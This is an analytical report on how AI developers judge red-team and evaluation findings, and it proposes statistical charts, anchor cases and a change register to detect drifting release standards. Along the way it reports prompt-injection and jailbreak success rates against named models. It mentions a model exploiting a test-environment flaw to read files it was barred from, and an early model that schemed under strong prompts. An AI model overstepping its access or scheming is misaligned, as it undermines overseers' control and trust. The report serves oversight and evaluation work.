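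Anthropic stopped reporting some older models on Gray Swan's benchmark because competitors in Gray Swan's contests had designed attacks specifically against them, which made them look weaker than newer models. The reason is sound, but it also applies to the browser test from April. Professionals had developed the attacks in that test against Opus 4.6, and the attacks succeeded against it in 80% of scenarios and against Mythos Preview in 0.7%. Anthropic noted the problem, and some of that gap surely reflects which model the attacks were developed against.

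### The missing limit

In the prompt injection sections of the four cards from May 2025, February 2026, April 2026 and September 2026, Anthropic gives no attack rate that would have stopped a release. Instead, it compares its results with those of other models. The closest thing in this area to a limit set in advance is OpenAI's minimum for the first stage of its cyber monitoring, which applies to detection rather than successful attacks.

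Anthropic has not consistently required each new model to do at least as well as the last one, though that could serve as a rule. It found that, without safeguards, Opus 4 resisted 71% of attacks and the older Sonnet 3.7 resisted 74%. With safeguards, Opus 4 resisted 89% and Sonnet 3.7 resisted 88%. Anthropic's commentary mentioned only that the safeguards had improved both new models' scores.

Anthropic has also narrowed the group of models it compares against. In February, it called Opus 4.6 its most robust model against prompt injection, and in April it described Mythos Preview as a major improvement on all previous models. In September, it described Fable 5.1 as "our most robust Fable-class model to date". The narrower claim was accurate, because Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did better than Fable 5.1 on some of the tests. But a company can keep making this kind of claim while the rate of successful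 attacks it accepts goes up.

The choice of attacker can reverse the models' ranking. The older coding attacker succeeded in 2.7% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.3% against Fable 5.1. The stronger one succeeded in 90.9% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.9% against Fable 5.1. Anthropic published both sets of results and made the stronger attacker its main test from then on. If it had also stated what success rate it would accept from that attacker, readers could check the results in the next card against that rate.

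### Hours needed to defeat safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its red team takes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the main result is that this time rose from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase.

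The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that protection varies across companies, so the 40-fold figure does not describe all of them. The figure also understates the improvement in safeguards if the testers became more skilled between the two tests.

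The time needed to find a jailbreak is still a useful measure because it keeps rising after success rates have fallen close to zero. When a team fails, the hours it spent are a minimum estimate of that time. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. That figure isn't comparable with the institute's several hours because the teams and tasks were different.

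### Deciding what counts as a break

Trajectory Labs reported 11 "candidate breaks". Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that Fable 5.1 had stayed within its policy in all of them. Four still ended in a working attack on a known software flaw, but Anthropic attributed the critical steps to a second, less capable model that the testers also used. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, but reports no test of this.

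Anthropic's reading is plausible, and the company gave enough detail for readers to disagree with it. But Anthropic reduced the count from 11 to zero by judgement, under a policy it wrote. Someone tracking acceptance should record both numbers. If testers report 11 candidates for a later model and Anthropic accepts all 11 again, its reasons will matter more than the count.

Anthropic rates jailbreaks on a scale based on how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the method works for, how much human effort the attack takes, and how easily others could find the method. A "critical" jailbreak would be severe on all four factors, and Anthropic has found no evidence of one for Fable 5.1. The factors are fixed, but the card gives no cut-offs for them, so two reviewers could place the same jailbreak at different levels.

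Anthropic's scale for rating misbehaviour by the model itself is less clear. One outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, then discovered that Fable 5 had used the same flaw. Anthropic rated the incident "low severity" and disclosed it for transparency. A repeated finding like this would make a good anchor case because the two models behaved in nearly the same way.

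Some anomalous findings have no published resolution. In February, Opus 4.6 was easier to hijack on Gray Swan's benchmark when it was allowed to reason at length, the reverse of the pattern in earlier models. Anthropic could not examine the cause because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios secret so that developers cannot train on them. Anthropic saw no such pattern in its other tests, released the model and said it was still investigating. It does not mention the investigation in the corresponding section of its April system card.

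### Red-team records and risk reports

Anthropic argues in its risk reports that the overall danger is low, and its system cards contain the separate findings of outside testers. The two kinds of document have different weaknesses.

| | Outside findings in system cards | Published risk reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes them | Testers, sometimes jointly with Anthropic, which adds a reply | Anthropic, with METR reviewing some of them |
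| Is the severity scale fixed? | Partly for jailbreaks; no common scale for deception or sabotage | No; ratings such as "very low" have no number attached |
| Is disagreement preserved? | Fully for Opus 4, less clearly since | Yes, in METR's separate reviews |
| Is the disposition public? | Often the fix, rarely who accepted what remained | Yes, for the overall risk |

Apollo's advice on Opus 4 remains the best example of preserved disagreement, since Anthropic published both the warning and its reply. The two agreed about more than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) cites the released model's limited ability as a main reason for rating its risk very low, and Apollo had said much the same about the snapshot. But Apollo did not think limited ability was enough to justify deployment, a difference that an overall rating would have hidden.

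The cards give less detail about how much weight a warning carries. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that internal teams wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities and another internal team criticised it. Outside evidence was used in that process, but Anthropic does not describe how the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer weighed any particular finding. A useful record would list each finding and name the person who accepted it.

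Outsiders also see only what the developer and testers agree to publish. In September, Anthropic asked another of its models to check whether the alignment section of its card was fair. The instructions listed acceptable reasons for leaving things out: to avoid revealing competitively sensitive information, drawing attention to ways of misusing the model, or publishing claims Anthropic could not support. Each reason is legitimate, but a reader cannot tell which one explains a particular gap.

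The UK AI Security Institute has kept much of its work private too. It writes in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had evaluated more than 30 models and shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies. Apollo needed Anthropic's permission to publish its results for the early version of Opus 4. Without that permission, outsiders could not have learned that the model Anthropic released schemed about as often under strong prompts as the early version did.

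## A scheme for charting acceptance decisions

A developer could use its own records of bad results to check whether its standard for acceptable results is drifting. The scheme has three parts: a log of every anomalous finding, a set of anchor cases mixed unmarked into each review, and a dated register of changes to tests and rules. It combines established practices from factories, hospitals and drug laboratories. The combination and the worked numbers are new to this report, and no developer appears to have tried the scheme.

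### Partial precedents

No AI developer, auditor or standards body seems to have published all three parts together. The closest match comes from research on AI judges, which are models that grade another model's output. When the grades fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become harsher. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates these explanations with a fixed set of anchor items that people have already graded. The current judge regrades the anchors at regular intervals. The anchors stay the same when the product changes, so any change in their scores must come from the judge.

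Li tested the method by swapping one Gemini model for another as the judge. With 200 anchors and one re-grading for every five new items, it detected the swap in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and a quarter as many re-gradings, it detected the swap in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. A panel of busy people cannot judge hundreds of old cases at every release, so a developer should expect to detect only large changes with its anchors.

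*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a CUSUM chart of how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge, but reports no trial of it. Neither proposal monitors the people who decide what to do about a result.

Other publications cover parts of the record-keeping. In *SAGE*, Eslamimehr (2026) describes a digitally signed release file that links a model's tests, unresolved findings, thresholds, approval and expiry date. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to keep a changelog for their safety framework and to review their adherence at least once a year, listing any lapses and the reasons for them. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors in its guidelines to verify that a model provider has recorded what it did about earlier audit findings.

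Accepting evaluation results consistently is still an unsolved problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how developers could apply their criteria consistently enough for outsiders to compare them.

### The findings log

Each anomalous finding gets one entry, which staff fill in at four points.

| When | What staff record |
|---|---|
| On discovery | When the behaviour happened, when someone noticed it, the model snapshot, the test version and how much material staff searched |
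| Before the decision | A severity score, the scorer's name and the suspected cause |
| With the decision | The disposition, the reasons, who accepted the remaining risk, who could have overruled them, and any limit on time or quantity |
| Later | What happened next |

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a similar record for decisions that rely on AI, covering who acted, who could have overruled them and what followed. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies document safety objections and answer them in writing, so the log should keep each objection with its answer.

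Severity scores let the developer distinguish a more lenient panel from a run of milder findings. The developer can use its early releases to estimate how often the panel accepted findings at each level of severity. This gives each new finding a predicted probability of acceptance, much as each heart patient had a predicted risk of death. On a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds, accepting a finding adds 0.51 if the panel used to accept such findings 20% of the time, but only 0.05 if it used to accept them 90% of the time.

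Staff who want a release to go ahead could keep the chart flat by underrating severity, much as surgeons could by overrating their patients' risk. *agent-risk* (2026), a framework for assessing changes to AI agents, has a similar weakness because a company could choose a measure of loss or a margin that favours approval. Its remedy is to declare the measure and the decision rule before anyone reads the results. For this chart, people who do not sit on the panel should score each finding before the panel meets, using a scale with written examples at each level. They should also rescore the anchor cases without knowing which ones they are. If the anchors' severity scores fall from one release to the next, scoring has become more lenient.

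Searching harder can also raise the acceptance rate without any change in the panel. Suppose a developer normally logs 40 findings and accepts 28 of them. It then searches harder, finds 40 additional minor problems, and accepts 36 of those. The overall rate rises from 70% to 80%, and a chart that ignored severity would probably signal within two or three releases. Severity scores remove most of this effect. The developer should also examine a fixed number of randomly chosen transcripts at each release and chart those findings separately, because the number of findings in that sample does not depend on how hard the developer searched elsewhere.

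Company lawyers may object to keeping the log at all, because a list of dangerous findings that the company knowingly accepted would help anyone suing it. The European code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this covers incident reports, not internal logs, and might not stop a court from using a log. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists clear liability rules among the conditions for auditing to work. *Who Can Say No?* argues that a company with good records can move fast "because it can defend every decision", but some reasonable decisions will look terrible after an accident.

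This objection probably needs a legal answer, such as the protected, no-fault reporting that airline staff use and that Barkett and colleagues recommend for AI. The alternative is worse for safety because, according to the European code, information about what led up to an incident may already be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident.

### Forty findings a release

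Suppose a developer logs 40 findings at each release, all equally severe to keep the arithmetic simple. The panel has historically accepted 70% of such findings as they are and required a fix, a safeguard or further investigation for the rest.

The developer sets its CUSUM to detect a doubling of the odds of acceptance, from 2.33 to 4.67, which would raise the acceptance rate from 70% to about 82%. Each acceptance then adds 0.163 to the sum and any other disposition subtracts 0.531, with the usual reset at zero. The sum falls by an average of 0.0454 per finding at the old rate and rises by an average of 0.0402 after the shift.

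An approximation by the statistician Abraham Wald gives the average number of findings before an alarm. With the alarm at h = 4, the two cases are:

- odds doubled: (h − 1 + e^(−h)) / 0.0402 = 3.02 / 0.0402, or about 75 findings
- no change: (e^h − h − 1) / 0.0454 = 49.6 / 0.0454, or about 1,090 findings

The same method gives the figures for other acceptance rates.

| True acceptance rate | Average findings before an alarm | Releases |
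|---|---|---|
| 70% (no change) | 1,090 | 27 |
| 75% | 260 | 6.5 |
| 82% (odds doubled) | 75 | 2 |
| 90% | 39 | 1 |

Wald's approximation ignores the small amounts by which the sum overshoots its limits. Allowing for them raises the main figures to roughly 80 findings for detection and 1,500 between false alarms.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. At that pace, the developer would detect a doubling of the odds in about seven months and have a false alarm about once every eight years.

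These figures are a partial answer to the complaint that AI companies release too few models for statistics to be useful. With only one data point per release, a CUSUM with the settings used earlier for factory data needs about eight releases, or nearly two and a half years, to detect a one-sigma shift. This comparison slightly favors the chart of individual findings, because a doubling of the odds is a larger change than one sigma. If each point were the percentage accepted out of 40 findings, one sigma would be about 7 percentage points, and the rise from 70% to 82% would be 1.7 sigma. A chart of those percentages would take about four releases to detect the rise, still twice as long as the chart of individual findings.

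The advantage depends on having enough findings. A developer that logged only five per release would need 15 releases to collect 75. It could also log milder findings, but the chart would then mostly measure how the panel treats those, and the panel could stay just as strict about them while becoming more lenient about serious ones.

### Baselines, new findings and shared causes

A small error in the baseline can cause frequent false alarms. If the panel's true long-run acceptance rate was 75% and the developer entered 70%, the chart would signal every six or seven releases even though nobody's standard had changed. Three releases provide 120 findings, which is only enough to estimate a 70% rate to within about eight percentage points. A developer should therefore use as many early releases as it can to set the baseline, and finalize it before the releases it wants to check.

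Self-starting charts, which Franck and colleagues mention, estimate the baseline from earlier observations as they go. This avoids the wait for a baseline, but gradual drift can shift the baseline too. With an old, fixed baseline, the chart can show whether the panel has become more lenient since the baseline period, but not whether it was already too lenient then.

Some findings have no baseline because nothing like them has happened before. The developer could score them by the harm they caused or could have caused, which makes them comparable with older findings even if the mechanism is new. Where that is impossible, it should list them separately from the main chart and add them to the anchors for later reviews. It should also track how many findings it classes as new, because it could avoid setting off an alarm by classing a finding that way.

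The calculation treats the 40 findings as independent, but many may have the same cause. If the findings come in groups of four and the panel always gives a whole group the same disposition, the chart would give a false alarm about every 31 groups, or roughly once in three releases instead of once in 27. The developer can avoid this by charting one decision per cause and keeping the individual findings in the log. Staff should assign the causes before the panel decides, since someone could otherwise combine an alarming run of acceptances into a single entry.

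### Thirty anchor cases

Anchor cases can isolate the panel's judgement, which the log cannot do because its findings are different each time. At each release, the developer mixes 30 old findings into the new ones, with the original files intact except for names, dates and verdicts. The panel judges everything together without knowing which cases are old.

Suppose six of the 30 verdicts change, all towards acceptance. If the standard had not moved and a changed verdict were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32, which is a two-sided exact p-value of 0.031. The 24 unchanged verdicts do not affect it. Five changes, all in one direction, would give 0.063, and six towards acceptance with one against would give 0.125, so the result depends on very few cases.

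The p-value also depends on how the developer chose the anchors. If the original panel had refused 20 and accepted 10, random inconsistency would produce twice as many changes towards acceptance as away from it, and the p-value for six out of six changes being towards acceptance would be about 0.09. An equal split of 15 accepted and 15 refused avoids this problem. Borderline cases are the most informative, because a panel will rarely change its mind about an obvious one.

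Even a well-chosen set of anchors gives a weak test. If the panel would now accept 40% of the 15 findings it once refused, and had not changed its mind about the other anchors, it would change six or more decisions only about 60% of the time. If it would now accept 20% of them, it would do so about 6% of the time. The developer therefore needs to combine results across several releases. Thirty anchors would also add three-quarters to the panel's workload when there are 40 new findings, and some members will recognise famous cases. Using obscure anchors helps, and so does asking members afterwards which cases they recognised.

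**Agreement between reviewers.** Before using anchors, the developer should have reviewers judge the same cases separately and measure how often they agree. If two reviewers each accept 70% of cases at random, they will agree 58% of the time by chance. Agreement on 80% of cases is therefore only about half of the possible improvement over chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52). Equally strict reviewers who disagree on a fifth of cases could easily produce six changed verdicts among 30 anchors, but about half of the changes would usually go in each direction.

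In a study by Abou Mrad and colleagues, three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to transcripts of 124 consultations and reached only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. If release panels are no more consistent, a change in membership could look like drift. The developer would need a clearer standard before it could learn much from charting the panels' decisions.

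Net change can hide important shifts that cancel out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three AI judges on the same research proposals. One new version was more lenient overall. Another gave 93% of the proposals in the main pool the same score, so its average was little help in identifying what had gone wrong. A release panel could become stricter about cyber findings and more lenient about deception. If six anchors moved each way, the net change would be zero, although the panel had reversed its decisions on 40% of the anchors. The developer should report how many anchors moved in each direction.

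Zhang and Yang also found that the third judge had become stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the wider pool, where the difference could have been due to chance. Anchors alone can exaggerate a shift, so the developer should compare anchor results with the log.

| Findings chart | Anchor verdicts | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No net change | No sign of drift |
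| Alarm | Towards acceptance | The panel has become more lenient |
| Alarm | No net change | The findings, the search or the severity scores have changed |
| No alarm | Towards acceptance | The drift is recent, or severity scores that are too low are hiding it |

**Learning.** A panel may have a good reason to accept an old finding. For example, engineers may have since shown that a faulty test caused it. *RADE* (2026) proposes comparing successive versions of an AI system on a fixed set of requests. It treats a changed outcome as a reason to inspect the request, since the change may be an improvement.

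A developer could separate learning from drift by having the panel judge each anchor twice, first from the original file alone and then with the facts that have emerged since. A verdict that changes when members see the new facts would suggest learning, while a first verdict that differs from the original decision would need another explanation. Panel members cannot forget what they know, so some learning will affect the first verdict too.

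Zhang and Yang tried something similar by giving the old and new versions of two judges identical facts about each proposal. This closed little of the gap between the versions, so different knowledge probably wasn't the main cause. Irrelevant facts also changed some scores, which is a reason to give the panel a neutral extra document with some anchors for comparison.

### The change register

The register lists every change that could alter a verdict without altering the model, including changes to tests, limits, attack methods, search tools, the severity scale and the panel's membership. Each entry gives the date, the reason, the evidence behind it and the person who approved it. When a test changes, the developer should run at least one older model on both versions, as Anthropic did when it adopted a stronger attacker for its prompt injection tests.

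Any change to an AI judge's model or instructions needs an entry. In one audit that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, researchers used an AI judge to confirm suspected errors in medical notes written by three commercial products. Changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If a developer used such a judge to find or score anomalous findings, editing the prompt could shift the charted results even if the developer's standards had not changed.

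Nobody should be able to rewrite an old entry without leaving a trace, which is why Eslamimehr's design uses signatures. The dates also help to distinguish changes based on new knowledge from changes excused afterwards. If the register shows that engineers discovered a faulty test in March and the panel became more lenient about its results in April, the fault is a credible explanation for the change, whereas an entry written after the alarm is much weaker evidence.

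### Looking at the results after every release

A developer that tests its anchors for drift after each release at the 5% significance level will eventually get a false alarm. Over ten independent tests, the chance of at least one is up to 40%. Li found that continuous monitoring was worse. Repeating a standard test after every observation gave a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, compare such repeated testing to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one looks significant.

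Always-valid tests let people check the data as often as they like. One version works like a bet against the claim that the panel still accepts 70% of findings. The stake starts at 1. Each acceptance multiplies it by 0.824/0.70, or 1.18, and any other disposition multiplies it by 0.176/0.30, or 0.59. If the claim is true, the bettor neither gains nor loses on average, because 0.70 × 1.18 + 0.30 × 0.59 is 1, apart from rounding. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20.

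The logarithms of these multipliers are the CUSUM's scores, 0.163 and −0.531. Unlike the CUSUM, the bet never resets, so a long good period shrinks the stake almost to zero. If the panel held its standard for five releases and the odds of acceptance then doubled, the stake would need about 300 more findings to reach 20, compared with about 75 for the CUSUM.

A compromise is to divide the original stake into 20 equal parts and start betting with one part at each release. If the shift began just as betting started with a new part, that part would take about 150 findings, or nearly four releases, to reach 20. The 5% limit still covers the whole scheme. A developer would get a much stronger guarantee than a CUSUM offers, but with roughly twice the delay.

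The developer can accumulate evidence from anchor verdicts in the same way. If it multiplies a stake by 1.5 for each change towards acceptance and by 0.5 for each change away from it, six changes towards acceptance bring the stake to 11.4, below the threshold of 20. Two more at the next release would bring it to 25.6. The p-value of 0.031 is adequate for a single test planned in advance, but a developer that repeats the test at every release should require the additional evidence.

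The guarantee for findings fails if the baseline is too low, because the bettor then gains on average even without drift. Using the top of the baseline's margin of error makes this less likely, but drift then takes longer to detect. Developers would not need to write all the software themselves. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a library that includes always-valid monitors for results that arrive in batches, as they do at each release.

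### Who may reset the chart

An alarm should start an inquiry rather than automatically stop a release. Staff would check the severity scores, shared causes, register and anchors. If the panel has become more lenient, the developer can restore the old standard, review recently accepted findings, and reset the sum to zero. Or it can decide that the new standard is right and adopt a new baseline.

Adopting a new baseline is the riskier step, so the people who approve releases should be able to propose it but not authorise it. *Who Can Say No?* applies a rule from banking: "The trader does not settle their own trades." An internal audit team that reports directly to the board, as Gomez and colleagues describe, would be well suited to authorising new baselines. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could also do this, since it can already request outside reviews of risk reports.

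As in the hospital example, whoever has the authority to reset the baseline should give written reasons and keep the original chart running. They should also count the resets, as a careful factory counts its concessions, because a developer that adopts a more lenient baseline after every alarm is not holding its decisions to any standard.

### What outsiders could chart

Published documents would support only a crude version of the findings chart. A developer might describe a handful of findings per release and what it decided about each. At five findings per release, detecting a doubling of the odds would take 15 releases. Because the developer chooses which findings to describe, a change in what it disclosed could also look exactly like a change in what it accepted.

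Outsiders could have more success charting severity. A research group could collect every published finding for which the developer's decision is known, remove the model names, dates and decisions, and have several experts rate the severity of each finding in random order. It could then check whether the developer had begun to accept findings as severe as those it used to fix. The group could also plot the worst finding accepted so far, as someone could have done for the O-rings. That line can never fall, and it will sometimes rise by chance as findings accumulate, so it is most useful beside the written limit in force at the time.

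Outsiders can also chart the reasons a company gives for accepting results. For each recurring explanation, such as that the model was only trying to finish its task, they can record when the company first used it and the most severe finding the company has since used it to explain. For tests with published limits, such as OpenAI's biology tests, they can record how many limits a model exceeded and what rating it then received. They can also compile their own change register from policy revisions and the notes on methods in system cards.

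Under the European code, signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before it goes on the market. If those reports listed each finding and its disposition, the AI Office could run the findings chart itself and apply one severity scale to several companies.

Nobody outside the company can run the anchor test, because it needs the company's own panel and confidential files. But the company could publish how many anchors the panel judged, how many verdicts changed, and in which direction, without revealing anything dangerous.
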